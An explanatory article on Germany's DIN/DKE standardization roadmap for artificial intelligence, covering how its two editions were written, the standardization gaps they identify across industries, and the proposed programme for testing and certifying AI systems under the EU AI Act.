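# Germany's DIN/DKE Standardization Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence

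## What the roadmap is, who commissioned it and how it was written

Germany's standardization roadmap for artificial intelligence lists the technical standards that AI still lacks and recommends how to fill the gaps. Germany's two national standards bodies wrote it for the federal economics ministry: DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, and DKE, which covers electrical engineering, electronics and information technology. DIN and DKE published the first edition, *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2020 and the second, under the same title, in 2022. Both are free to download in German or English.

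The roadmap is a set of non-binding recommendations. It is not a standard, although standards bodies wrote it. DIN and DKE call it a "living document", meaning that they intend to keep revising it. A recommendation goes beyond advice only if a standards committee takes it up and writes the document it calls for.

### Standards, specifications and laws

In the 2020 edition, DIN and DKE use machine translation as an everyday example of where a standard would help. To compare translation programs, researchers mostly use a score called BLEU, which goes up to 100 and measures how closely the word sequences in the machine's text match those in translations by human experts. In 2020 the best systems scored just over 45, and a text that scored 15 needed heavy reworking. The measure is crude because it doesn't reflect how serious an error is, even when a misplaced "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence.

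A standard could specify which measure to use, how to run the test and what score is good enough for a given type of text, such as an operating manual. DIN and DKE sketch thresholds of 35, 40 and 45, with higher thresholds where a bad translation could do more harm.

In the same sketch, machine translation of witness testimony in court is prohibited, and only a legislator can impose such a ban. Standards, by contrast, are voluntary unless a contract, law or regulation refers to them. Their authority comes from the way they are written. Manufacturers, consumers, researchers, public authorities, testing institutes and other interested parties can all join the committee, and they have to reach consensus on the text.

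A full standard takes time, and some subjects are too new for one. Specifications such as the DIN SPEC exist for those subjects, and they need neither full consensus nor the participation of every interested party. For example, a few firms and institutes could publish a translation test as a DIN SPEC, and a committee could turn it into a full standard once the method had been shown to work.

### Who writes standards at which level

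Standards are developed at national, European and international level, and the same experts often work at more than one level. DIN has been Germany's standards organisation since 1975, under a contract with the state. It represents the country at CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. DKE does the same for electrical engineering at the European body CENELEC and at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A third European body, ETSI, handles telecommunications.

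DIN and DKE run a joint committee on AI, which settles the German position and sends delegates to the joint ISO/IEC committee and its European equivalent, JTC 21 at CEN and CENELEC. According to slides by DIN (2023), the German committee had more than 100 experts in November 2022. According to the same slides, CEN and CENELEC write their own standard when no international one exists and there is a good enough reason to have one.

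Almost 90 percent of DIN's and DKE's work was already European or international in 2020, so the roadmap is a national plan for standards that Germany mostly cannot write alone. German delegates can propose a subject, submit a draft and offer to lead the project, but they have to persuade the other countries.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

Harmonized European standards carry more legal weight than the rest, and they are the reason the roadmap matters for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed this law in April 2021. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, and they are general: a system must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, for instance. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonized standards. DIN and DKE describe how one comes about:

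1. The Commission announces in its yearly work programme where it wants standards. It drafts a request, discusses the draft with standards bodies, stakeholders and specialists, and puts it to a vote of the member states.
2. The European standards bodies accept the request, and their committees write the standard.
3. During the drafting, a consultant whom the Commission pays assesses whether the text fulfils the request and properly reflects the requirements of the law.
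4. The Commission decides whether to list the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only the listing gives it legal effect. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally if it thinks that the standard falls short of the law.

A manufacturer that follows a listed standard gains the presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For example, the law requires software for screening job applicants to be accurate, but does not specify a test or a number. If there is a listed standard, the firm selling the software can run the tests it describes and document the results. Otherwise the firm has to devise and justify its own method, which is allowed but which DIN and DKE expect to involve more paperwork.

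Under the Commission's draft, manufacturers of some high-risk systems could also assess their own products if they had applied harmonized standards in full. Otherwise they had to bring in a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated for such assessments. If no listed standard covers a requirement, there is no presumption of conformity for it, and the manufacturer must show compliance some other way.

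The draft also allowed the Commission to set technical requirements itself, which the law calls common specifications, if suitable standards were missing. DIN and DKE want this only as a last resort. They argue that it would create a parallel system with competing requirements, and that standards committees are more inclusive and transparent. Their argument has some merit, since any interested party can join a standards committee. But DIN and DKE are hardly neutral, because common specifications would bypass the procedure they run.

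### From the AI strategy to two editions

The roadmap originated in the national AI strategy that the federal government adopted on 15 November 2018, which set out measures in twelve fields of action. Under the tenth, "Setting standards", the government undertook to develop a roadmap for AI standards in a joint project with DIN. It also proposed reviewing existing standards to see whether they suit AI.

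Work started eleven months later, on 16 October 2019, with an event at the economics ministry in Berlin that drew about 300 people. A press release from the ministry (BMWi) and the standards bodies DIN and DKE, *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019), announced seven workshops, whose topics working groups would then take up. Wolfgang Wahlster, an AI researcher and chair of the project's steering group, said there that the roadmap would list the missing standards in order of urgency.

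DIN and DKE presented the first edition at the government's Digital Summit in November 2020, after about a year of work. In the foreword, Wahlster and DIN's chairman Christoph Winterhalter wrote that Germany was the first country to produce a comprehensive analysis of this kind.

At the end of 2020 the government updated its AI strategy and called for a programme that would build on the roadmap, start specific standards projects and carry the results quickly into international standards. It also raised the strategy's funding up to 2025 from three billion euros to five billion. Standards work accounts for a small part of that money, which also covers research and training.

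The Commission proposed the AI Act five months after the first edition was published. For that edition, DIN and DKE could draw on the Commission's earlier White Paper on AI, but they had no draft law. The second edition therefore had the extra task of identifying the standards that the Act would need. The Commission did not publish a draft of its standardization request, which covered ten subjects from risk management to cybersecurity, until May 2022, months after the working groups had started.

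The launch for the second edition took place online on 20 January 2022. DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI* (2022) reports that about 600 people attended and that interested experts had until 30 January to register for a working group. The finished roadmap went to the economics minister, Robert Habeck, again at the Digital Summit, on 9 December 2022, less than eleven months after the launch, according to DIN's *Second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap AI*.

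### Working groups and steering bodies

Both editions came out of working groups, each with its own subject. In 2020 there were seven:

- basic topics
- ethics
- quality, conformity assessment and certification
- IT security
- industrial automation
- mobility and logistics
- medicine

The 2022 edition had nine groups. Those on financial services, energy/environment and "sociotechnical systems" (AI together with the people and organisations that use it) were new. Ethics no longer had its own group and became part of the basic topics. Each group reviewed the existing standards in its field, described the requirements and difficulties, and used these to list standardization needs. In 2022 the groups also worked through specific uses of AI in industry to find out what was missing.

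DIN and DKE say that some 300 experts contributed to the first edition and more than 570 to the second. The first edition's foreword thanks 185 authors and 88 other participants. Some of the group heads came from companies with a direct interest in the outcome. Microsoft's German subsidiary provided a co-head for the group on basic topics in both editions, and a Deutsche Bank employee led the group on financial services. The Federal Office for Information Security, a government agency, co-led the work on testing and certification in both editions.

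Each edition has a chart of who sat in the working groups. Read in the order of their legends, the charts give these shares:

| Members from | 2020 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies (2022: 500 or more employees) | 28% | 30% |
| Smaller companies (2022: up to 499 employees) | 14% | 19% |
| Associations | 12% | 5% |
| Research institutes | 17% | 16% |
| Universities | 15% | 13% |
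| Public sector | 8% | 6% |
| Foundations and non-profit organisations | 1% | 9% |
| Trade unions (2020: with employers' liability insurers) | 5% | 2% |

The German text of the second edition, DIN and DKE's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, has the same figures in the same order.

Companies held almost half of the places in 2022, up from 42 percent. Together with associations, many of which speak for industry, they held 54 percent in both editions. The clearest change was in the share of foundations and non-profit organisations, which grew from almost nothing to 9 percent. Trade unions had 2 percent, or about a dozen of the 570 people. Neither chart lists consumer organisations separately, so it is hard to tell how strongly consumers were represented. In their 2022 recommendations, DIN and DKE say the sociotechnical perspective is underrepresented in standards work generally, and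 they ask standards bodies and policymakers to promote balanced participation, for example by civil society.

A smaller body of senior figures oversaw the working groups. For the first edition this was the steering group under Wahlster, which had twenty members from industry, politics, science and civil society and met six times in 2020. In May 2021 three federal ministries (economics, research and labour) replaced it with a coordination group for AI standardization and conformity. The new group had 17 members, including Wahlster and Winterhalter again, representatives of the metalworkers' union IG Metall and the association of the TÜV testing companies, and managers from Bosch and IBM. A circle of 24 experts supported it. The coordination group had a wider job than the steering group, which had mainly overseen the writing. DIN describes the new group as responsible for putting the recommendations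 into practice.

For both editions, the last step was a closed meeting in which the senior body and the heads of the working groups adopted the final recommendations by consensus. Several hundred people had supplied the material, but a few dozen decided on the recommendations at the front, five in 2020 and six in 2022. This is a narrower consensus than the one behind a standard, where every interested party can take part in the committee that decides.

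### Two aims and many addressees

The stated aims of the 2020 edition are to support the international competitiveness of German industry and to raise European values to the international level. The 2022 edition keeps both aims.

DIN and DKE argue that standards help research results reach the market, and that open interfaces give small and medium-sized firms access to customers abroad. They add that whoever gets its own rules adopted internationally has a head start, because it can build on what it already does. They estimate that standards benefit Germany by 17 billion euros a year. That figure covers all standards, so it doesn't show how much AI standards would contribute.

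China and the United States push their own ideas in international standards committees, and DIN and DKE warn that these ideas may conflict with European ethical guidelines. DIN and DKE leave it to society and politics to decide what is ethical, but they think standards can help put existing values into technical practice, for instance by protecting against discrimination.

DIN and DKE connect the two aims because they expect AI products that respect European values to find more acceptance worldwide than American or Chinese ones. They may be right, but they offer no evidence, and the aims can also conflict. A demanding test for discrimination costs a German manufacturer money whether or not foreign customers care about the result.

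DIN's 2024 progress report, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI*, lists among the roadmap's goals recruiting AI specialists for standards work and strengthening Germany's presence in international committees. The open call brought in 570 experts, so it helped with recruitment even before the recommendations were written.

Peter Altmaier, the economics minister in 2020, wrote in his greeting that the recommendations were aimed mainly at people who work on standards, and also at policymakers and the testing and certification sector. The 2022 edition puts industry first among its intended readers, followed by testing and certification, politics, research and civil society. Yet much of what DIN and DKE ask for in 2022 depends on the federal government. Their top recommendation is a programme for testing and certifying AI systems. They call federal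 funding "essential" for a list of projects under it, including the cost of sending experts to the standards committees.

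## The gaps it found in AI standards, from basic terms to five industries

A standardization need is a numbered entry for a standard that is missing or has to change. For the second edition, each working group reviewed its field, ranked the needs it found by urgency, from short-term to long-term, and assigned each to standards bodies, researchers or policymakers.

Published counts of the needs differ. DIN and DKE gave the number as "over 70" in the first edition. Two years later they put that edition's total at 78 "recommendations for action and needs", and the second edition's at "more than 116". DIN's short summary, *Recommendations for Action for AI Standardization*, gives exactly 116. Totals of 83 and 122 are also in use. These probably include the main recommendations, since the first edition has five (78 + 5 = 83) and the second has six (116 + 6 = 122).

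The four topics that concern every industry account for 51 of the 116 needs, which leaves 65 for the five industries. The working groups divided the 51 like this:

| Topic | Standards bodies | Researchers | Policymakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic topics | 21 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Safety and security | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Testing and certification | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Sociotechnical systems | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

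The totals are a poor guide to how much is missing, because the needs vary widely in size. For example, Need 01-26 is for a committee to turn one existing DIN SPEC on deep learning into a full standard, while Need 01-16 is for ways to measure whether a language model's output is true.

### Need 01-16: measuring a language model

The second edition came out nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the experts wrote about language models before most people had used one. They drew on their own work and on focus groups with publicly funded German and EU projects. They named OpenAI's GPT-3 and Luminous, from the German company Aleph Alpha, as examples of models that can handle tasks without being specifically trained for them.

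The roadmap found plenty of research on evaluating language systems, but little of it was settled. The metrics kept changing, and a score was only as good as the test data behind it. Benchmarks existed for some applications, but their quality varied widely.

Need 01-16 therefore calls for standard measures of a model's correctness, precision, plausibility and self-consistency, so that buyers can judge a model and compare it with others. A model is self-consistent if it doesn't contradict itself on related questions. For example, a tester could ask when a company was founded and then how old it is, and check that the answers agree.

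There was also no standard for measuring the quality of text, audio or video training data, or for deciding whether a collection was good enough to train on. The experts wanted methods for describing and measuring different kinds of bias, such as political and gender bias, and for keeping hate speech out. They noted that the term "language model" would have to be defined first.

The working group assigned this need to standards bodies, and the experts recommended sending their language proposals to JTC 21, which has a working group on language processing. But they added that measuring truth might be technically feasible only in some well-defined domains, if at all. For example, a tester can check a model's answers about approved drug doses against a list, but no such list exists for most of what people ask a general-purpose model.

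Five more needs deal with language technology. They call for:

- common programming interfaces, so that customers can compare and switch providers
- ways to connect language models to structured knowledge bases
- testing and auditing of language systems that support critical decisions, with patient representatives involved in healthcare
- a measure of how well technology supports each European language
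- a check of which AI Act requirements existing standards already cover

Meeting these needs would make general-purpose models measurable, comparable and easier to build on. The needs don't include testing by the provider for dangerous abilities or likely misuse before a model is released. They also don't establish who is responsible when one firm builds a high-risk product on another firm's model. The experts mostly saw the risk as coming from the application, as the Commission's draft law did at the time.

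### What the urgency ranking can show

The ranking records what people close to the work thought should come first, which helps a committee with few experts choose its next project. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a gap causes, because the groups ranked needs by judgement and many members worked for companies with a stake in the result. Each group also ranked only its own list, so the rankings can't be used to compare an urgent need in medicine with an urgent one in finance.

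The urgency of a need also doesn't indicate whether anyone knows how to write the standard. Need 02-11, on robustness, is an example. Researchers can attack a model with manipulated inputs and count how often it fails, but DIN and DKE point out that these methods don't yet work for every model and that there are no reference values. A committee could describe such a test today, but would have no sound basis for setting a pass mark.

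Safety engineering has a similar gap. For ordinary software, engineers assign a safety level to a function, and the level determines which tests and code reviews they must carry out. These levels rest on long experience, and an international standard allows them only in fields that have it. The safety group concluded that AI in safety-critical uses is not yet such a field. The group knew of no procedure that could establish whether a detection system would spot a pedestrian in every case.

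As an alternative, the group recommends assurance cases. The manufacturer sets out a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each step, and an assessor checks the steps one by one. This makes weak points visible, but the group concedes that it doesn't supply the missing evidence, so they assigned that need to researchers.

Other assignments are harder to understand. Need 01-16 went to standards bodies despite the doubt about feasibility. Need 01-06, a European standardization project on classifying AI, went to policymakers. Need 02-04 concerns which rules an autonomous machine should follow when it weighs one collision risk against another, a question that neither researchers nor standards committees can settle alone. The safety group says such ethical issues are cultural and social, and that standardization cannot unify them.

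### Common terms, classes and values

The second edition takes its definition of AI from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard from 2022. Under that standard, an AI system is a constructed system that produces results such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions in line with human objectives. These systems take in information from sensors or people. They differ in how much context they use, how closely humans supervise them and whether they adapt to new data.

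The roadmap's safety chapter uses the definition of AI from the European Commission's draft AI law, which covers only software and lists the techniques that count as AI. Yet the chapter also describes this definition as too broad and says it draws no clear line between AI and conventional software. "Risk" has two meanings in the roadmap. Safety engineers use it to mean the probability and severity of injury or damage, while the draft law also includes threats to fundamental rights. These inconsistencies are good evidence for the first need the roadmap lists, 01-01, which is the need for terms that hold across all industries.

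To describe a particular system, DIN and DKE propose three dimensions:

- **Method:** classical AI such as search and planning, knowledge representation and inference, machine learning, or a hybrid of these.
- **Capability:** perceiving, processing, acting or communicating.
- **Criticality:** no or minimal, certain, considerable, substantial, or unacceptable potential for harm.

The roadmap's ethics chapter gives the example of a smartphone app that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer. Under this scheme, the app would be a machine-learning system that perceives and processes. Its criticality is harder to determine because the harm depends on whether users treat the result as a reason to see a doctor or as a substitute for seeing one. Need 01-06 would make the scheme a standard way of describing AI products, which could simplify technical documentation and the EU's planned database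 of high-risk systems.

On ethics, the second edition mostly calls for procedures that developers can follow. The developers of the skin app would state which values matter, such as equal treatment, and turn them into design decisions, such as training on images of all skin colours. Developers would also collect data on how a system behaves in use and re-evaluate it when necessary or at fixed intervals, for example every three years. Need 01-12 has the longer-term aim of putting ethical concepts into a form that machines can use. The group assigned this need to researchers because it did not think standards could meet it yet.

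The security needs are more practical. In a "data poisoning" attack, someone manipulates the training data so that the model behaves wrongly. The security experts want to break an AI system down into its data and processes and match each attack to an established security goal, which for data poisoning is the integrity of the training data. Existing protective measures, such as records of where data comes from, would then apply to AI too, and committees would have to write new measures only for attacks the existing ones don't cover.

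### Humans as part of the system

Recommendation 3 is for developers to treat people as part of the system from the first planning stage to daily operation. The draft AI Act required human oversight but didn't specify who should see what or when they should step in.

DIN and DKE use the example of software that suggests job applicants. Suppose that 30 percent of similarly qualified applicants are women. The employer might decide that a fair shortlist has between 25 and 35 percent women, monitor the actual share, and set the deviation at which a person must intervene or suspend the system. A standard can require the employer to set and justify such a range, but the employer decides what counts as fair, within the law.

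The draft law also mentioned a "stop button", which in this setting means that staff can disregard the software's decision, or suspend the software temporarily and decide themselves. This works only if staff can still do the job without the software, which the working group lists as an open question. Many ergonomics standards don't help because they were written for static machines.

The roadmap recommends publicly funded pilot projects on involving the people affected, as well as standards for oversight and transparency. Employers and unions remain responsible for pay and working conditions, where standards can at most add detail to the law.

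### What became of the first edition's recommendations

Of the first edition's five main recommendations, only the "Trusted AI" programme grew into the second edition's proposal for testing and certification.

**Data reference models** were meant to give companies in a supply chain a common way to describe data, so that their AI systems could exchange it automatically. The second edition keeps this aim in recommendation 6, which covers data from different sectors. In recommendation 2, DIN and DKE also ask the public sector to support infrastructure that collects, checks and shares datasets for training and testing. They want standards to assess whether a dataset is representative, complete, free of errors and balanced. As examples of gaps, they note that two prominent collections of street scenes for automated driving contain no e-scooters, and that a search found 60 datasets of this kind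 for cars but only two for railways.

**The basic security standard** was to be an umbrella standard, combining existing IT security standards and tests and adding what is specific to AI. It is no longer a main recommendation, but the roadmap still lists a general standard with supplements for individual industries as need 02-08.

**The initial criticality check** was meant to show quickly whether a system could endanger fundamental rights or democratic values, so that developers of harmless systems could proceed freely. The draft AI Act introduced its own risk classes, which serve much of the same purpose. The remaining need, 01-13, is for a simple overview for manufacturers and users. The working group argues that the Act sorts systems mainly by area of application and gives makers of less critical products little guidance.

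The first edition recommended a use-case analysis to identify standardization needs from typical industrial applications. The second edition no longer lists this as a separate recommendation because the working groups adopted it as a method.

### Industrial automation and mobility

Manufacturing generates about a fifth of Germany's gross value added. A factory combines machines and software from many suppliers, so the main concern is whether they can work together. The roadmap calls for a standard description of AI methods (need 05-05) and guidance on how engineers should develop, test, operate and maintain systems that contain AI (need 05-04).

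The digital twin, a digital model of a physical plant, shows why common data descriptions matter. It compares the plant's actual state with the intended one and sends back corrections. If suppliers describe their machines' data differently, each connection to the twin needs custom work.

In mobility, the central difficulty is the open road, where designers cannot list every situation an automated car will meet. DIN and DKE ask whether a driverless car may pass a parked car at a given speed when a small child could run out from behind it. Human drivers take this risk every day, but the designers of an automated car have to decide in advance how much of it is acceptable. Older vehicle safety standards deal mainly with component failures. A newer one, ISO 21448, covers cars that work as designed but whose design doesn't suit the situation.

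Recommendation 5 calls for standards for vehicle approval that continues during operation, a catalogue of good development practice, evidence that an independent body can check, and minimum safety requirements. These requirements would depend partly on the "socially accepted residual risk". Engineers can estimate the risk, but someone with a wider mandate than a standards committee has to determine how much of it society accepts.

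### Medicine: systems that change after approval

The second edition is most specific about medical AI that keeps learning. Such a system can improve with new cases and corrections of its mistakes, but each change makes it different from the version that passed the tests. The draft AI Act required the notified body that had certified a system to approve any later change that could affect its conformity. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires clinical validation.

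DIN and DKE distinguish two ways of updating an AI system. The system can learn continuously from local data and adapt to a region, a hospital or even a group of patients, or the manufacturer can release updates in stages and put each one through a simplified assessment.

One of their use cases is software that looks for tooth decay in X-rays. Suppose the manufacturer wants to retrain it on images in which dentists have corrected its findings. Recommendation 4 names three problems that standards bodies and policymakers would have to solve first:

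1. **Tracing the data.** Nobody can say in advance how much data the system will need, and anything that has entered the learning database may turn out to matter. The manufacturer usually can't just hand the data over. There have to be rules for managing and sharing it, so that an auditor can trace how the software changed.
2. **Validating the update.** A defined process has to check the new version against protection targets specific to medicine. For this software, an obvious target would be a limit on the share of cavities it misses. The process may need validation itself, because a faulty test would let faulty updates through.
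3. **Releasing it.** An "agile release/conformity assessment process" would carry out the clinical validation of the improved system without recertifying all of it each time. Conditions fixed beforehand would determine which updates can go out automatically.

The closest model is a US Food and Drug Administration proposal described in the roadmap. Under it, the manufacturer states in advance which changes it expects in the system's performance, inputs or intended use, and submits a protocol of tests to show that the risks stay under control. For instance, the maker of the dental software might get permission to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines, but not to extend it to gum disease. An update that stays within the plan and passes the tests needs no new certification.

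Staged updates look much easier to approve than continuous local learning, because an assessor can compare each new version with both the previous one and the one originally approved. The comparison with the original matters because many small changes, each acceptable, can add up to a large one. With local learning, every hospital ends up with a different system, and a small hospital may not have enough cases to show that its version is still safe.

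Both approaches lacked recognised test requirements and procedures in 2022, especially in Europe. Recommendation 4 therefore starts with a publicly funded project on medical imaging, cancer detection, automated intensive care and sepsis. Hospitals, manufacturers, researchers, testing companies and standards bodies would work together on each topic, and a project office would turn the results into standards and test methods. The release process is still at the research stage, but its goal is clear enough to guide the work.

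### Financial services, energy and the environment

DIN sums up the financial needs as a series of questions, mainly about which data a decision model may use and when it has enough information to decide fairly. For example, if a bank uses AI to decide on loans, leaving out an applicant's sex doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other details, such as career breaks, can reveal some of the same information. A standard could specify how to compare outcomes between groups, but how large a difference is acceptable is partly a legal question, as with the range for the job shortlist.

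DIN also asks whether models of customer behaviour could leak data, and how AI fits into a bank's existing risk management. Data leakage also comes up among the basic topics, where need 01-24 calls for research into how much personal information an attacker could reconstruct from a trained model.

For energy and the environment, the main need is data that can move between sectors. One use case, a smart grid that manages power supply and consumption autonomously, requires compatible data from producers, networks and buildings. Recommendation 6 also proposes a new way to calculate the carbon emissions of electricity. Those emissions vary with place and time as wind and solar output rise and fall, so a control system can't use an annual average to work out when to run a machine.

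The same recommendation also covers AI's own consumption. It calls for a method of assessing an AI system's runtime, accuracy and sustainability together, so that buyers could see, for example, how much extra electricity a small gain in accuracy requires. DIN and DKE wanted the pilot projects for recommendation 6 to start in the first half of 2023, within months of publication.

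## The proposed programme for testing and certifying AI systems

A company can call its AI system reliable or fair, but a buyer usually cannot check. DIN and DKE pointed out in the first edition that without good test methods, nobody can substantiate a claim that an AI system is trustworthy. Two testers who use different data and measures can reach opposite verdicts on the same product. They need agreed criteria for what to measure, and tests that give the same result when someone else repeats them.

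DIN and DKE also warn that the lack of such tests endangers AI's economic growth. They give no figures, and companies have since adopted AI widely without a general certification scheme. They make a narrower, more convincing point that a hospital or bank that has to answer for a system needs evidence from someone besides the seller.

### From "Trusted AI" to recommendation 1

The first edition proposed a national programme called "Trusted AI", to start as soon as possible. It would develop test criteria, try them out with industry in pilot projects and turn them into standards. Product tests would check the system itself, for instance how well it handles manipulated inputs. Process tests would check how the organisation behind the system documents decisions, tracks versions and responds to incidents. DIN and DKE wanted both because providers update AI services so often that a product test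 alone soon goes out of date.

The programme was to build on joint work by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Both also led the working group on certification, so they knew the subject well but were recommending an expansion of their own work.

Recommendation 1 of the second edition goes further. The scheme would certify AI products, complete AI systems and management systems, which are an organisation's rules and processes for handling AI. The standards bodies would design it and manage the programme jointly with the BSI. DIN and DKE asked the federal government to pay for:

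- a certification procedure that fits the existing international rules for accreditation
- research on uncertainty in neural networks, explainability, test tools and ways of combining test results
- the transfer of the results into standards, including the experts' work on the committees

They named no sum, and justified the request partly by saying that the draft AI Act required a certification programme for all applications. This overstates the requirement. The Act requires conformity assessment, which providers carry out themselves for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

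The scheme would also leave out ethics. A tester could measure whether a system makes more mistakes with women than with men, but would not judge whether anyone should use such a system.

### How a test would work

The roadmap gives the example of a credit card fraud detection system that involves three organisations. The card operator supplies transaction data and is responsible for its quality. An AI provider feeds the data into a learning system, which produces rules for recognising fraud. The provider is responsible for those rules. A bank runs an expert system, a program that applies explicit rules, to flag suspicious payments as they come in. The bank answers to the customer for the whole process.

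DIN and DKE describe the test procedure in general terms. For the fraud system, it might run like this:

1. The tester describes the object: what the system does, which AI techniques it uses and which organisation supplies each part.
2. The tester analyses the risks in the system's actual setting. These include harm the system could do, such as blocking genuine payments, and harm that others could do to it, such as criminals probing its rules. The tester estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would cause.
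3. The tester turns the risks into requirements for each component. To limit wrongly blocked payments, the data might have to include enough unusual but genuine purchases, the rules might have to stay below a set rate of false alarms, and the bank's software might have to let staff release a payment quickly.
4. The tester writes a test specification, which states what to test and how deeply. A shallow test might consist of reading documents, while a deep one examines the inside of the model.
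5. The tester evaluates effectiveness and correctness. A rule that flags payments above 500 euros can be correct, in that it works exactly as specified, and still be ineffective because thieves spend 490 euros at a time.
6. The tester traces the partial results back to the risks they came from and combines them into a verdict on the whole system.

DIN and DKE wanted to set this out in two international standards, TAISEC for the criteria and TAISEM for the method. The names recall ITSEC and ITSEM, European documents on IT security testing from the early 1990s that also separated effectiveness from correctness.

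The method comes from a field where developers can specify quite precisely what a product should do. It suits learning systems less well because, as DIN and DKE noted in 2020, their behaviour depends on what they have learned as well as on their code, and they will not always be right. A test has to define how much accuracy is enough and what protects users when the system is wrong.

### Why good partial results are not enough

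Suppose 1,000 out of a million card payments are fraudulent. The AI provider's rules catch 95 percent of the fraud and wrongly flag 1 percent of the genuine payments. The bank would then flag 950 fraudulent payments and 9,990 genuine ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged payments would be fraudulent, even though both percentages look good in a test report.

The provider's test can't determine whether the bank's use of the system is acceptable, because that depends on what the bank does with the result. Only asking customers to confirm a flagged payment by text message may be acceptable, but blocking their cards probably isn't.

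The data can cause a similar problem. The card operator's records may be accurate and complete but contain few purchases from a country where many of the bank's customers spend their holidays. If the provider uses these records for both training and testing, both will include few such purchases. All three parts can then pass their tests while the system as a whole fails those customers. Fraud also changes over time, so a system that does well when tested as a whole may do worse later.

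According to DIN and DKE, contracts between the three organisations usually can't cover these dependencies in enough detail. They propose examining every module and combining the results. But "the composition of test results" is one of the topics on which recommendation 1 proposes funding research. Need 03-03 calls for a standard on translating the risks of a whole system into requirements for its AI components, because that didn't exist either. So in 2022 the third and sixth steps, which connect the parts to the whole, still lacked an agreed method.

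### Who checks the testers

A manufacturer can test its own product, and a customer can test what it buys, but only a third party with no stake as seller or user can certify it. DIN and DKE want requirements to be neutral, so that all three can use the same text.

A certificate is only worth something if the certification body is competent, and somebody has to check that too. The existing system for this has several levels, and the roadmap's scheme would fit into it:

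| Level | What the standards cover | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accreditation bodies | How Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, must work |
| 2 | Types of activity | Whether the job is testing, inspection or certification |
| 3 | Testing and certification bodies | Whether the laboratory is competent and impartial |
| 4 | Test methods for a particular field | How to measure the share of fraud the system misses |
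| 5 | The tested object | What the fraud system has to achieve |

DAkkS is the only body that may accredit testing organisations based in Germany. Levels 1 to 3 already worked for other products, and committees were writing many AI standards for Level 5. Level 4 was the weak point, because none of the nine documents DIN and DKE list there, on subjects such as suppliers' declarations and IT security, deals specifically with AI. An accredited laboratory could therefore have shown that it was well run but had no recognised AI test to carry out.

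The working group also asked for qualification criteria for people who test AI security and privacy, and for comparisons in which several laboratories test the same thing. Such comparisons would show whether a test is repeatable.

### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

Certification matters most where the law requires it before a product can be sold. As DIN and DKE describe the Commission's draft, the maker of any stand-alone system listed as high-risk would need an assessment by a notified body unless the maker applied harmonized standards in full. The notified body would inspect the maker's quality management and technical documentation, with unrestricted access to the training and test data and, if necessary, access to the source code.

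Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires outside assessment in far fewer cases:

| High-risk AI system | Route to market |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has applied harmonized standards or common specifications in full | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body |
| Biometric system without such standards, or whose provider has applied them only in part | Notified body |
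| Other listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | Self-assessment, even if no harmonized standard exists |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product law, generally with a notified body |

The biometric systems here are those that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. For products, a manufacturer can avoid outside assessment only by following harmonized standards, where the product law allows this. If the product uses AI, those standards must also cover the Act's requirements.

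The Commission's draft already treated biometric systems differently from the other listed uses. The roadmap's account omitted this distinction, which made outside assessment look much more common than it would be. A firm that sells recruitment software can assess its own product whether or not it follows a harmonized standard. Following one would still help, because it brings the presumption of conformity.

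Even the roadmap's example, a bank's fraud detection system, falls outside these rules. The adopted Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The bank might still choose to get a certificate to reassure its customers or its management. A general certification scheme would have to attract many of its applicants without a legal requirement.

### One scheme and many thresholds

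The main objection to the proposal is that a scheme for all applications can't set a maximum error rate for any one of them. It would have to cover fraud detection, tumour detection and speech recognition, and no single rate suits all three.

DIN and DKE divide the work between general tests and sector-specific standards. For example, a general test measures how accurately a diagnostic system matches X-ray images to diseases, and a medical standard then determines whether that accuracy is good enough to support a radiologist. They admit that nobody has yet turned the Act's reliability requirements into measures and target values, and that doing so takes knowledge of the field. In the first edition, they add that even the choice of measure can depend on the use. Some components, such as the numerical representations of words in language software, have no quality measure of their own.

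This division of work is sensible, since a hospital and a bank can use the same test method with different pass marks. But it leaves the hardest decision, where to set the pass mark, to the sector committees. Until they decide, a buyer can learn from a general certificate how a system performed in a known test, but not whether that is good enough for the buyer's purpose. A label that doesn't make this clear could do harm by leading people to trust the system more than the test justifies.

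The measurements themselves also have gaps. For example, an explanation tool might report that a bank refused a loan because of the applicant's low income, but a tester who doesn't know the real reason can't tell whether the tool is right. Need 03-02 therefore calls for test data with known answers, for instance from simulations, so that testers can check the tools first. Security testing has a similar problem. DIN and DKE cite a review which found that common measures of how thoroughly a test covers a model had little relation to how well the model withstood attacks.

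These gaps affect product tests more than process tests. An auditor can already check whether a company records its training data and investigates failures, even if nobody has agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation.

### What came of the programme

The largest testing project close to the proposal is ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), which began in March 2021. It belongs to KI.NRW, the AI platform of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. In *Die Weichen stellen für Künstliche Intelligenz*, Filiz Elmas (2021), who coordinated the roadmap at DIN, puts the project's total volume at about 10.8 million euros and lists three aims: criteria and methods ready for standardization, testing tools, and commercial services based on the results.

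Fraunhofer IAIS leads the project, and the BSI is an associated partner. According to DIN's *Certified AI*, the other partners include DIN and the universities of Cologne, Bonn and Aachen, and the project has been extended from February to December 2026.

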